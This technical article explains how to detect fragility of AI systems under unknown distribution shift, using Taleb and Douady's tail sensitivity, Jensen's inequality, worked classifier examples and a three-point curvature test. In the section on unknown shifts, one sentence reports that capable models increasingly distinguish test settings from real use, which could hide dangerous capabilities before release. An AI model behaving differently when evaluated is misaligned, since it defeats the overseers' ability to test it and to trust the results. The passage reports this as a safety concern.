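# Detecting fragility of AI systems under distribution shift without specifying the shift distribution

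## Fragility and unknown distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers tested an AI system and the conditions in which it is used. A system is fragile under shift when a modest shift makes its worst outcomes disproportionately worse. A classifier that reads scans well at one hospital may make serious errors at another with an older machine, and a language model that summarises tidy documents may fail on contradictory ones. Nobody can specify in advance which shifts will occur, or how often, so several methods, most of them from finance, statistics and operations research, are designed to detect fragility without that knowledge.

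The reference distribution is the distribution that the available test data come from. A loss is a number that measures how bad an outcome is, with higher numbers meaning worse outcomes. For a classifier, the loss is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. For a robot arm, it might be the distance in centimetres between the gripper and its target. The tail consists of the rare, very high losses. The threshold K is the loss above which an outcome counts as a failure. For example, the arm may still hold the object after missing by two centimetres but drop it after missing by five.

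*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists four types of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any input stays the same. In label shift, the same phenomena occur at different base rates. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and right answers changes. In adversarial shift, someone picks the inputs to cause errors.

A good test score gives little protection against any of them. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) considers a hypothetical analyst in 2015 who trains two standard models, a gradient-boosted tree model and a random forest, to predict whether a person is using healthcare services. The two models had almost the same accuracy on fresh data from 2015, but their accuracy diverged dramatically in later years. The 2015 averages gave no indication of which model would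 stay accurate.

### Why the next shift has no known distribution

No general method can estimate how conditions will change and compute the resulting loss. This holds even in the much easier case where an analyst already has plenty of inputs from the new conditions and lacks only the correct answers. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without further assumptions, these inputs determine the new error rate only if they also determine how the correct answers now depend on the inputs, which they usually do not.

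Suppose half of the reference patients are ill, and a blood marker appears in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. A classifier that diagnoses illness whenever the marker appears errs on 20% of patients. At a new clinic, 84% of patients have the marker. If this is label shift, the clinic sees more sick people (90% of its patients), and the error rate drops to 12%. If it is covariate shift, patients with the marker and patients without it are each as likely to be ill as before, and the error rate rises to 23%. The inputs are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which error rate is right without an assumption about the kind of shift.

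Before deployment the analyst does not have even the new inputs. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, a single-author preprint, studied the simple situation in which the world alternates between a calm state and a crisis state. The increase in average loss after deployment is then exactly

(crisis share in use − crisis share in training) × (loss in crisis − loss in calm).

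If crises make up 5% of the training data and 20% of later use, and the model errs 10% of the time in calm and 50% in crisis, the error rate rises by 0.15 × 0.40, or 6 percentage points. On 25 years of global equity indices, a penalty that Poudel computed from the crisis share that actually occurred tracked the realised rise in loss (rank correlation 0.729). This correlation is partly built into the formula, and the same penalty estimated from training data alone showed no significant correlation. Poudel could learn from the training data what a crisis looks like, but could not use it to predict reliably when one would arrive.

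Developers usually test for distribution shift by listing possible shifts in advance. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that studies that inject data errors or simulate a changed data mixture enumerate the failure modes and sources of shift at design time. Work on forecasting rare failures has the same limit. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to make its tail risk easier to forecast, then changed the family of prompts between fitting and deployment. Forecasts still improved by a similar factor, though their absolute error was higher. However, the training used samples of the anticipated deployment prompts, so the experiment did not test unforeseen shifts.

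For the most capable models, being tested is one of the conditions that change between evaluation and deployment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

### Accelerating harm and Jensen's inequality

Because the distribution of shifts is unknown, the methods examine how the system responds to stressors. A stressor is a measurable condition that an experimenter can raise or lower, such as sensor noise. The response curve is the system's loss as a function of a stressor's level. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez, 2026) used four stressors for language-model agents, each on a scale from 0 to 1: contradictory evidence, excessive detail, ambiguous references and out-of-date information.

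The idea that fragility lies in the shape of this curve comes from Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and former options trader. *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles* (Taleb, 2012) starts with a king who has sworn to crush his son with a large stone. He escapes the oath by having the stone broken into pebbles, which weigh the same in total but do far less harm. Similarly, one crash into a wall at fifty miles an hour does more damage than ten crashes at five, because each additional unit of stress adds more harm than the one before.

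Taleb also argues that harm to fragile things must accelerate as shocks get larger. Small shocks vastly outnumber large ones (the earth has around 8,000 imperceptible earthquakes a day), so if harm were proportional to shock size, the small ones would have added up and destroyed the object long ago. This argument works for cups and houses, which accumulate damage, but it carries over poorly to a classifier, since processing a slightly noisy image does not wear the classifier out. Acceleration therefore has to be measured in learned systems.

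The mathematics behind the intuition is Jensen's inequality. A curve is convex if it bends upward, so that the straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. For a convex loss L and a fluctuating stressor X, with E standing for the average,

E[L(X)] ≥ L(E[X]).

When loss is convex, the average loss under fluctuation is at least the loss at the average level. Taleb's example is traffic: travel is slower with 90,000 cars in one hour and 110,000 in the next than with 100,000 in both, because ten per cent more cars can lengthen a journey by up to fifty per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that a trip takes 38 minutes with 90,000 cars, 40 with 100,000 and 60 with 110,000. If the two extremes are equally likely, the average trip takes 49 minutes, compared with 40 under a steady flow of 100,000 cars. The nine extra minutes come entirely from variability, and there would be none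 if travel time rose linearly with the number of cars.

This section uses losses unless a source uses payoffs, as much of the finance literature does. A payoff is a loss with the sign reversed, so higher payoffs are better. A convex loss is therefore a concave payoff, and both indicate fragility. *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, Taleb's letter to *Nature*, describes fragility as a concave response because it uses payoffs. The bad tail is on the left of a graph of payoffs and on the right of a graph of losses.

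In the same letter, Taleb claims that measuring fragility requires neither an item's history nor its statistics, only a judgement on whether it is accelerating towards harm or benefit. This claim makes the approach attractive for unknown shifts, but it presupposes that somebody has picked the right stressor. Also, an error rate cannot exceed 100%, so a response curve that bends upward at moderate stress must flatten later.

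### Two classifiers with the same average error

Two hypothetical image classifiers, A and B, each have a 10% error rate at the reference noise level. A has a one in ten chance of misclassifying any given image. B misclassifies every image from one group, which makes up 10% of the data, and no others. Lowering and raising the noise by one step gives the following error rates.

| Classifier | One step less noise | Reference noise | One step more noise |
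|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 10% | 19% |
| B | 8% | 10% | 12% |

Lowering the noise by one step reduces A's error from 10% to 9%, while raising it by one step increases the error to 19%. The same steps change B's error from 10% to 8% and 12%. Over this range, A's response curve is convex and B's is linear, so noise that fluctuates around its usual level raises A's average error but leaves B's at 10%. However, all the reference data have the same noise level, so finding A's 19% error requires adding noise, not just sorting or reweighting the data.

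B has a different weakness, which shows up in its conditional risk, the expected loss given the input or group rather than the loss on one example. Conditional risk is 10% everywhere for A, but for B it is 100% in the bad group and zero outside it. On a thousand test images, each classifier makes about a hundred errors, so their losses, recorded as zeros and ones, look alike. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) treats this as the central difficulty of its method, because the analyst observes only the loss on each example and must estimate conditional risk with a second model. It is also not obvious which groups to check. In the paper's data on the blood thinner warfarin, a dosing model's error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone.

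If the bad group grows from 10% to 20% of the inputs and the noise stays the same, B's error doubles to 20% while A's stays at 10%. According to a proposition in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), the effect of any change in group shares depends on how far the shares move, how much the groups' risks differ, and whether the move is towards the riskier groups. A's risk is the same in every group, so changing the shares has no effect on it.

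A is therefore the worse choice if noise may rise, and B is worse if the mix of inputs may change. Calling a system fragile tells the reader very little unless the stressor is named. B's error rises steeply but linearly as the group grows, so a test for curvature and a test for groups with high error can rank the two systems in opposite order.

### Fragility and its near relatives

Average error cannot separate A from B, and neither can the probability of a loss, at least under a single set of conditions. A scanner that misreads 5% of images at every noise level is risky but not fragile to noise, while one that misreads 0.1% today and 20% after one more step of noise carries little risk on the reference data but is very fragile. In *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, Taleb and Douady (2012) define fragility as the sensitivity of harm beyond K to the spread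 of outcomes on the bad side. They reject the economists' habit of deriving risk from people's dislike of uncertainty, because a coffee cup is fragile even though it has no preferences.

Everyday usage is looser. De la Chica and colleagues call a system robust if it keeps its performance under stress, fragile if it degrades, and antifragile if it eventually benefits. By that standard, A and B are both fragile to noise, and only the stricter criterion of acceleration distinguishes them. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of antifragile AI safety, uses "resilience" to mean the ability to recover after a shock, which is separate from how much harm the shock does.

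Out-of-distribution detection, a large research field, aims to detect unfamiliar inputs, but this does not show how fragile a system is. An alarm based on the inputs alone would go off equally for A and B when the noise rises, though A's error climbs by nine points and B's by two. Many detectors are also weak at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a standard detector, which measures distance in the network's internal features, would flag dogs. It scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped.

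Harm can also occur without any unfamiliar inputs. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines systems that abstain when unsure, including the case where the right answers change but the input distribution does not. Comparing old and new inputs then provides no corrective signal. Monitoring detected only 11.3% of a small shift of this kind within 2,000 probes.

Robustness to a chosen attack is closer to fragility because both concern bad cases. The usual test, as *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes it, searches for the alteration to an image that raises the loss most, within a size limit. The tester has therefore specified the shift completely. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) objects that this framework misses natural variation such as lighting, weather and camera defects. Robustness to one kind of change also does not guarantee robustness to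 the other. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) describes a known trade-off in which training against attacks makes a model worse under shift, but also identifies particular regimes in which such training helps.

Nearly every AI system has some small distribution shift that would damage it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves this for any system that fails on some task, by moving a little probability onto that task. For example, moving 5% of the probability onto B's bad group raises B's error from 10% to 0.95 × 10% + 5%, or 14.5%. We therefore can't distinguish fragile systems from sturdy ones by checking whether such a shift exists, but we can by measuring how large the shift is and how quickly the damage grows.

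### Four routes to detection

Four methods replace the unknown distribution of shifts with something an analyst can choose or measure, and each makes its own assumptions. In the first, the analyst moves a stressor up and down by equal steps and checks whether harm accelerates. In the second, the analyst sets an unacceptable average loss and finds the smallest shift that produces it. In the third, the analyst allows only very small shifts and measures how fast the worst expected loss rises as they grow. In the fourth, the analyst extrapolates from the largest losses observed so far to losses not yet observed.

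## Fragility as the sensitivity of the tail to spread

Taleb and Douady define fragility as the sensitivity of harm beyond K to the spread of bad outcomes. They treat acceleration as a means of detecting fragility, and often its cause, whereas Taleb's letter to *Nature* defines fragility as acceleration. A payoff can meet one definition without meeting the other, even if it has only a single bend.

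Taleb and Douady use payoffs, so an outcome fails when it falls below K. The coffee cup discussion at the end uses losses again.

### The definition step by step

The definition starts from a fixed reference value Ω near the centre of the distribution, such as the target or the usual result. The semi-deviation, s, is the average distance by which outcomes fall below Ω, where outcomes above Ω count as zero. The tail shortfall, ξ, is the part of that average that comes from outcomes below K. With X for the payoff,

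s = average of (Ω − X), counting only outcomes with X < Ω

ξ = average of (Ω − X), counting only outcomes with X < K

V = dξ/ds.

V is the tail sensitivity. Taleb and Douady call it "tail vega", after the traders' word for the sensitivity of an option's price to volatility.

Suppose a delivery robot makes ten trips, and the payoff of each is how many minutes early it arrives, so a late trip has a negative payoff. Five trips arrive early or on time, and the others arrive 1, 2, 4, 9 and 14 minutes late. Let Ω be zero, and let a trip fail if it is more than ten minutes late, so K is −10. The late minutes add up to 30, and dividing by ten trips gives a semi-deviation of 3 minutes. Only the trip that was 14 minutes late falls below K, so the tail shortfall is 14 divided by ten, or 1.4 minutes.

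If every deviation grows by 20%, the semi-deviation rises to 3.6 minutes. The trip that was 9 minutes late becomes 10.8 minutes late, which puts it past K, and the worst trip becomes 16.8 minutes late. The tail shortfall therefore almost doubles, to 2.76 minutes.

Tail sensitivity depends on the size of the step. A 1% increase in spread pushes no new trip past K and gives a tail sensitivity of only 0.47. Taleb and Douady therefore also define a version with finite steps, which compares the shortfall after an increase in s with that after an equal decrease. They recommend it where thresholds are involved, because a system with a short left tail that ends just before K can show no sensitivity to a tiny change. With steps of 20% each way, the robot's shortfall is 2.76 minutes at the higher spread and 1.12 at the lower one, so the tail sensitivity is (2.76 − 1.12) / (3.6 − 2.4), or 1.37.

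Many risk measures used in finance divide the shortfall by the probability of falling below K, which gives the average outcome among failures. Taleb and Douady leave out this division, which would make the robot appear slightly better after the change. Its failed trips were 14 minutes late on average before the change. Afterwards, two trips fail, 10.8 and 16.8 minutes late, and the average drops to 13.8 because the new failure is mild. Counting failures alone would avoid this mistake but would ignore how late the trips are. A robot that is eleven minutes late on one trip in ten has the same failure rate as one that is two hours late equally often.

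Taleb and Douady differentiate with respect to s because analysts usually know ordinary outcomes much better than extreme ones. Analysts estimate the spread from results near Ω and extrapolate to K, and Taleb and Douady locate fragility in the unstated assumptions of that extrapolation. When V is high, a small error about ordinary outcomes becomes a large error about failures. Taleb and Douady use the semi-deviation instead of the standard deviation because it stays finite for some heavy-tailed distributions whose standard deviation is infinite.

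### Gaussian and power-law tails

For a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) centred on Ω, the tail sensitivity has a simple formula. If K lies k standard deviations below Ω, and the whole distribution stretches or shrinks in proportion, then

V = (1 + k²) × e^(−k²/2).

At k = 2 this is 5 × 0.1353, or about 0.68. The semi-deviation is 0.399 standard deviations and the tail shortfall is 0.054, so outcomes beyond K account for 13.5% of the semi-deviation but only 2.3% of cases.

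The proportional response, which is the percentage change in shortfall divided by the percentage change in spread, is easier to interpret. It equals 1 + k², or 5 at two standard deviations, so a 1% rise in spread raises the tail shortfall by about 5%. Nearly all the extra shortfall comes from additional failures, and the average outcome among failures worsens by only about 0.25%.

Because of these ratios, small test sets can lead to large errors in estimates of the tail. A standard deviation estimated from a hundred Gaussian outcomes is typically off by about 7%. If the true standard deviation is 7% higher than the estimate, the shortfall beyond two estimated standard deviations is 38% higher than expected, and the shortfall beyond four is almost three times as high as expected.

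Uncertainty about the spread also raises the expected shortfall. Suppose the spread is equally likely to be 20% higher or 20% lower than the estimate. The average spread is unchanged, but at k = 2 the average tail shortfall is 24% higher than at the estimated spread. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the shortfall grows at an increasing rate as the spread rises. The effect comes from the second derivative of ξ with respect to s, which Taleb and Douady call second-order fragility.

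In a power-law tail, the probability of an outcome more than a distance d below the centre falls in proportion to d^(−α), where α is the tail exponent and a lower α means a heavier tail. Stretching the distribution by 1% raises that probability by about α per cent at every distance, so the shortfall also rises by about α per cent. The proportional response therefore settles at α, whereas in the Gaussian case it grows without limit. The table below compares the Gaussian with Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution with α = 3, scaled to the same standard deviation.

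| Distance of K below Ω | Gaussian: tail sensitivity | Gaussian: rise in shortfall per 1% of spread | Power law: tail sensitivity | Power law: rise in shortfall per 1% of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 1.21 | 2% | 1.00 | 2.0% |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.68 | 5% | 0.52 | 2.6% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.11 | 10% | 0.28 | 2.8% |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.006 | 17% | 0.17 | 2.9% |

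The Gaussian has the higher tail sensitivity at two standard deviations, but the power law's is about thirty times higher at four. Taleb and Douady remark more generally that fragility depends on the threshold K, so one exposure can be more fragile than another at a threshold near the centre and much less fragile at a distant one. Ranking two systems by fragility therefore requires first defining what counts as a failure.

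The percentages can mislead in the far tail. At four standard deviations, the Gaussian shortfall is proportionally six times as sensitive to spread as the power law's, but it is close to zero, and the power law's shortfall is about 140 times as large. Assuming the wrong kind of tail therefore causes a far bigger error than misjudging the spread by a few per cent. The fourth method addresses the separate problem of estimating the tail exponent from data.

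Taleb and Douady call a distribution b-robust beyond K if its tail sensitivity is at most b at K and at every threshold further out, so a lower b means a more robust system. Beyond two standard deviations, the Gaussian is 0.68-robust and the power law is 0.52-robust, since both have their highest sensitivity at the near end of that range. By this measure the heavy-tailed power law looks more robust, which is misleading for anyone worried about extreme failures. Taleb and Douady also offer a stricter version, which requires the sensitivity to stay bounded when multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with distance. The Gaussian meets this requirement whatever the rate of growth, while the power law never does.

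A payoff with a floor is robust in the strongest sense below that floor. In their example of an insured house, once the damage exceeds the deductible, further damage costs the owner nothing, provided the insurer can pay. This kind of robustness is also half of their definition of antifragility, which requires limited sensitivity to spread in the left tail and gains from spread on the right. They stress that one number cannot capture antifragility, so it is not just fragility with the sign reversed.

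### The kind of change behind the spread

All the figures so far apply to a distribution that stretches in proportion. Because Ω is fixed, the semi-deviation also rises when every outcome gets worse by the same amount. Taleb and Douady count this as an advantage, since one measure then covers both greater variability and a worse average.

However, the tail sensitivity depends on how the distribution changes. For the same Gaussian system with K at two standard deviations, it is 0.68 if the distribution is stretched, 0.26 if the whole distribution slides to the left, and about 1.04 if a small share of cases moves to a point ten standard deviations below the centre. The last change might happen when a new group of inputs appears on which the system fails badly. The formal definition handles this dependence by requiring a family of distributions indexed by one parameter. The analyst must therefore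 assume the form of the change before computing V, but not its size or probability.

Taleb and Douady argue that V is still a usable guide when the analyst has the wrong distribution, as long as certain "paradoxical effects" do not occur. As the semi-deviation rises, the left tail might fatten and then thin out, so that V overstates the fragility. It might also thin out and then fatten, which is more dangerous because V then understates the fragility. Taleb and Douady exclude both effects by assumption. One sufficient condition is that the true distribution is wider than the assumed one at every percentile, or narrower at every percentile. This is plausible for a sensor that becomes noisier overall, but less so for a language model whose answers improve on most prompts after an update and get much worse on a few.

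### Intrinsic and inherited fragility

Engineers can seldom observe how the tail of a system's payoff changes with the payoff's own spread, but they can often vary a source of stress outside the system. Taleb and Douady therefore distinguish two kinds of fragility. Let X be a source of stress, expressed so that lower values are worse, and let the payoff be Y = g(X). Intrinsic fragility is the change in Y's tail shortfall per unit change in Y's own semi-deviation, while inherited fragility is the change per unit change in X's semi-deviation. A house's fragility to earthquakes is inherited, as is an option's fragility to the price of the underlying share.

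By the chain rule,

inherited fragility = intrinsic fragility × (change in Y's semi-deviation per unit change in X's).

The last factor measures how strongly the system passes on both ordinary and extreme variation. A system can thus have high inherited fragility because it amplifies all variation. Inherited fragility also depends on the units of measurement, unlike intrinsic fragility, which is a pure number. For example, measuring delays in seconds instead of minutes multiplies inherited fragility by sixty. Inherited fragility can therefore be compared between two systems only when both use the same scale for the outcome and the same scale for the stressor.

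Intrinsic fragility has a different weakness, which affects most classifiers. If a right answer has payoff 0 and a wrong answer −1, with Ω at 0 and K anywhere between −1 and 0, every error falls below K. The semi-deviation and the tail shortfall then both equal the error rate, so the tail sensitivity is 1 for every classifier, regardless of its accuracy. For systems scored this way, an analyst has to use a graded loss, use the conditional risk of each group, or measure how the error rate responds to a stressor, which is the inherited kind of sensitivity.

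### The transfer theorem

Taleb and Douady give two theorems on when a system turns an ordinary source of stress into a more fragile outcome. Both concern intrinsic fragility. They assume that g rises with X, is smooth, and leaves the centre in place, so g(Ω) = Ω. They also assume that a greater spread raises the probability of falling below any given level under Ω.

The fragility transfer theorem then states that Y is more fragile at g(K) than X is at K if, and only if,

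∫ H(x) g″(x) dx < 0,

where the integral runs over all x below Ω. Here g″ is the second derivative of g, which is negative where the payoff is concave, and H is what they call the transfer function. It works as a weight: it determines how much a bend in the payoff at x contributes to fragility at K, and in which direction.

They write H in terms of option prices, but the idea does not need them. Think of a concave payoff as a straight line with many small bends, where each bend makes the slope steeper from that point leftwards. A bend at x magnifies the part of every outcome that lies below x. When the spread rises, the bend therefore adds something to the rise in Y's semi-deviation; call this addition A(x). It also adds something to the rise in Y's tail shortfall, B(x), which counts only the outcomes beyond K. Let A(Ω) and B(Ω) be the rises that X itself shows, so that X's tail sensitivity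 is B(Ω)/A(Ω). Then

H(x) = B(x)/B(Ω) − A(x)/A(Ω).

The first term is the percentage increase that the bend causes in the numerator of the tail sensitivity, and the second is the percentage increase in the denominator. If the numerator grows by more, the ratio rises and Y is more fragile than X; otherwise, the ratio falls or stays the same. Adding up all the bends, each weighted by its sharpness −g″(x), gives the integral in the theorem. Taleb and Douady reach the same result by writing both sensitivities as integrals of the slope of g and integrating by parts.

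The fragility exacerbation theorem identifies where H is positive. If a bend is at K or further out, every outcome below it is also below K, so the bend adds the same amount to the numerator and the denominator. This moves the fraction towards 1, so the tail sensitivity rises if it was below 1 and falls if it was above. For a single-peaked distribution such as the Gaussian, the tail sensitivity is below 1 whenever K lies beyond a threshold Θ. H is then positive for every bend below a point κ between K and Ω, so a payoff that is concave below κ and straight from κ to Ω is more fragile than the stressor.

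For the Gaussian, the threshold is where (1 + k²) × e^(−k²/2) = 1, which gives k = 1.585, the figure that Taleb and Douady report. Concavity makes the tail beyond this threshold more fragile by this measure, but it can make the nearer tail less fragile. With K at one standard deviation, for example, the theorem does not apply, and doubling the slope of the payoff below K lowers the tail sensitivity from 1.21 for X to 1.13.

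### A payoff with one kink

We can check the theorems with a simple payoff. Let X be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, let Ω be 0 and K be −2, and let the payoff equal X down to a kink, below which its slope doubles. (The theorems require a smooth payoff, but rounding off the kink slightly makes almost no difference.) The second and third columns of the table give the rise in the payoff's tail shortfall and semi-deviation per unit rise in the standard deviation of X. Intrinsic sensitivity is the rise in shortfall divided by the rise in the payoff's semi-deviation, while inherited sensitivity is the rise in shortfall divided by the rise in X's own semi-deviation, which is 0.399.

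| Payoff | Rise in tail shortfall | Rise in semi-deviation | Intrinsic sensitivity | Inherited sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, slope 1 | 0.270 | 0.399 | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| Slope doubles below −2 | 0.324 | 0.453 | 0.715 | 0.812 |
| Slope doubles below −1 | 0.432 | 0.641 | 0.674 | 1.083 |
| Straight line, slope 2 | 0.540 | 0.798 | 0.677 | 1.353 |

The kink at −2 raises the intrinsic sensitivity from 0.677 to 0.715, as the exacerbation theorem predicts. It adds 0.054 to both rises, which increases the numerator by 20% but the denominator by only 13.5%.

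Moving the kink to −1 makes the payoff worse at every X below −1, yet the intrinsic sensitivity falls very slightly, to 0.674. At X = −2, the payoff is −3 instead of −2. The kink now magnifies many moderately bad outcomes between −1 and −2 as well as the failures. This raises the numerator of the sensitivity by 60% and the denominator by 60.7%, so the two effects almost cancel. When K is −2, the transfer function H changes sign at about −1.03, and the kink lies just above that point. The result does not contradict the exacerbation theorem, which requires the payoff to be straight between the sign change and Ω.

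By contrast, the kink at −1 raises inherited sensitivity by 60%, to 1.083, because the stressor's own semi-deviation does not change when the payoff bends. This number matters to an operator who expects the stressor to become more variable. Intrinsic sensitivity measures only whether failures grow faster than the system's ordinary bad results would suggest, and with the kink at −1, those results already point to larger failures.

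The last row contradicts the summary in Taleb and Douady's introduction, where they claim that inherited fragility is equivalent to concavity on the left side of the distribution. The payoff in that row is a straight line with slope 2, which has no concavity anywhere, but its inherited sensitivity is twice that of the stressor and the highest in the table. Their theorems compare intrinsic fragilities, which do not depend on the slope of a straight line. Inherited sensitivity is still at least that of the stressor if the payoff has slope 1 at the centre and is concave everywhere below the centre.

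Later summaries are even less precise. In *Working With Convex Responses*, a paper on cancer treatment, Taleb and West (2022) describe the growth of the tail as proportional to the concavity of the response, and suggest that one can gauge this growth from the nonlinearity below K. But the payoff with the kink at −1 is straight below K, so an analyst would find no curvature there, even though the inherited sensitivity has risen by more than half. The analyst also has to examine the response between the centre and K.

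Other definitions do not use the tail. *A concept of antifragility for dynamical systems* (2024), for instance, sets no threshold and calls a system antifragile when mixing two inputs gives a better result than constantly applying their average. The payoffs with kinks at −2 and −1 are both fragile when judged by curvature alone, but only the one with the kink at −2 is more fragile than the stressor by intrinsic tail sensitivity. It is therefore important to know which definition an author is using.

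### What the survival of a coffee cup implies

The theorems give the consequences of a concave response. Taleb's argument from survival, sketched earlier, would, if sound, establish without any measurement that fragile things have concave responses. From here on, responses are expressed as losses, so the claim becomes that harm is a convex function of stress.

Taleb supposes that a cup receives a million more taps of a hundredth of a pound per square inch than blows of a hundred pounds. If one such blow would break the cup, and harm were proportional to stress, ten thousand taps would do as much damage as the blow, and a million would do enough to break the cup a hundred times over. Similarly, if the damage from a fall were proportional to its height, about nine thousand jumps of one millimetre would be as bad as a fall from thirty feet.

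The cup's survival gives a rough lower bound on how sharply harm must accelerate. If harm grows as stress to the power p, a million taps, each a ten-thousandth as strong as the breaking blow, do 10^(6 − 4p) times the harm of that blow in total. The cup survives them only if p exceeds 1.5. If harm grows with the square of stress, the taps together do 1% of the harm needed to break the cup.

This calculation assumes that harm accumulates. A body that repairs itself between shocks could survive proportional harm indefinitely, as long as each injury healed before the next few arrived. The argument also depends on a long record of small shocks, which a newly trained model does not have. Classifier B's success so far does not rule out the linear rise in its error. Taleb and Douady set linear harm aside because they expect people to notice and fix it early, but people can notice it only if the stressor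 has varied.

Whether harm is convex also depends on the scale used to measure stress. Taleb's small earthquakes, about three million a year below magnitude 2, illustrate this. A magnitude 6 earthquake releases about a million times as much energy as one of magnitude 2, so a year's small earthquakes together release at most about as much energy as three of magnitude 6, spread over the entire planet. Houses would easily survive them even if damage were proportional to energy. Yet the same damage would be convex in ground movement, because energy increases much faster than ground movement from one magnitude to the next.

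Radiation is a useful test of the survival argument, because everyone alive has survived many small doses. The standard model extrapolates from high doses to low ones and treats cancer risk as proportional to dose. Taleb and West side with the model's critics, but they cite a 2012 laboratory study by Neumaier and colleagues rather than the survival argument. The study found that DNA breaks in human cells cluster at what appear to be repair centres. The survival argument could not have settled the matter, since most people would also be alive if the risk were small and proportional to dose.

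Taleb's later paper, *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (2018), is more cautious about the shape of harm near zero. He allows that a response starting at zero may be concave, linear or convex, though few medical examples seem to be concave or linear. He conjectures that smooth responses that start out flat are initially convex. A curve that starts flat and then rises has to bend upward somewhere, so much of the conclusion follows from assuming a flat start. He also notes that harm levels off once a thing is totally broken, which is why Taleb and Douady limit their claim to stress below the breaking point.

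A gap would remain even if all the assumptions about accumulation held. Survival supports at most the inequality

h(nz) > n × h(z) for n > 1,

where h is the harm from a shock of size z. In words, one large shock is worse than several small ones of the same total size. Taleb and Douady infer from the equivalent inequality for payoffs that the curve is concave, which for losses means convex. That does not follow. Taleb derives the inequality from convexity in the 2018 paper, and this direction is valid if zero stress does zero harm, but the reverse is not.

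As a counterexample, suppose harm equals the square of stress up to a stress of 2, then rises by 2.5 for each further unit. Stresses of 1, 2 and 3 then cause harms of 1, 4 and 6.5. Harm per unit of stress keeps rising, from 1 to 2 to about 2.17, so a large shock is always worse than equivalent small ones. But the step from 1 to 2 adds 3 units of harm, while the step from 2 to 3 adds only 2.5. A stress that alternates between 1 and 3 therefore does 3.75 units of harm on average, less than the 4 units from a steady stress of 2. The object passes the test of the stone and the pebbles, yet it does better under variation around a stress of 2. This cannot be inferred from the object's survival, because survival compares tiny shocks with the breaking point, while the effect of fluctuation depends on how the curve bends near the stress at which the object normally operates.

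## A three-point test for accelerating harm

Taleb and Douady's theorems connect the growth of the tail to the bend in a system's response. An analyst can look for that bend with only three measurements:

1. Choose a stressor, a midpoint and a step. The midpoint is the level around which conditions might vary, such as the usual amount of sensor noise.
2. Measure the outcome at the midpoint, one step below it and one step above it, keeping everything else fixed.
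3. Average the two outer outcomes and subtract the outcome at the midpoint. The result is the curvature statistic H.
4. Repeat with a wider step.

With f(x) for the outcome at stressor level x, m for the midpoint and Δ for the step,

H = [f(m + Δ) + f(m − Δ)] / 2 − f(m).

When f is a loss, a positive H means that raising the stress by one step adds more harm than lowering it by one step removes, which signals fragility. H also equals the increase in average loss when the stressor spends half its time at each of the two outer levels instead of staying at m.

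Classifier A has error rates of 9%, 10% and 19% as noise increases, so its H is 14% (the mean of 9% and 19%) minus 10%, or +4 percentage points. Classifier B, with error rates of 8%, 10% and 12%, has an H of 0. B's H is also 0 if the stressor is the size of the group that B always misclassifies. The same is true of any other stressor that only changes the proportions of two fixed kinds of case, because average loss is then linear in those proportions, however badly the system does on the worse kind.

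This version of H comes from Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that does not represent the Fund's official views. Taleb and Douady use a ratio instead of a difference:

H (ratio) = ½ × [f(p + ½Δp) + f(p − ½Δp)] / f(p),

where p is the midpoint. A ratio above 1 signals fragility and a ratio of 1 signals a straight line. With the same three measurements as before, the ratio is 1.4 for A and 1 for B. The ratio version moves the stressor by only half of Δp each way, so anyone comparing published values has to check how large the steps really were.

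The ratio has drawbacks that the difference avoids. Suppose unreadable images in A's test set added 40 points to its error rate at every noise level. The difference would still be +4 points, but the ratio would drop from 1.4 to 1.08, even though noise would do as much extra damage as before. The ratio also becomes very large when the outcome at the midpoint is close to zero, and its meaning reverses for positive payoffs, where fragile systems score below 1. From here on, H means the difference.

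### A deficit forecast

Taleb and Douady illustrate the test with a hypothetical government that expects unemployment to average 9% over the next three years and therefore forecasts a deficit of 200 billion in its own currency. In the past, unemployment over such periods has varied by one percentage point on average. The government's model gives a deficit of 75 billion at 8% unemployment and 550 billion at 10%. Unemployment one point lower than expected would therefore reduce the deficit by 125 billion, while unemployment one point higher would increase it by 350 billion. The deficits at 8% and 10% average 312.5 billion, so H is 112.5 billion. If 8% and 10% are equally likely, the deficit forecast is too low by that amount, even though the unemployment forecast is right on average.

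The step here is one mean deviation, the average distance of a quantity from its own average. If unemployment averages 9% with a mean deviation of one percentage point, its average overshoot and undershoot are each half a point. Suppose the deficit passes through the three calculated points, following one straight line below 9% unemployment and a steeper one above it. The expected deficit is then 200 + 0.5 × 350 − 0.5 × 125, which is again 312.5 billion, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. If the deficit curves smoothly, the expected deficit also depends on how extreme the larger deviations are.

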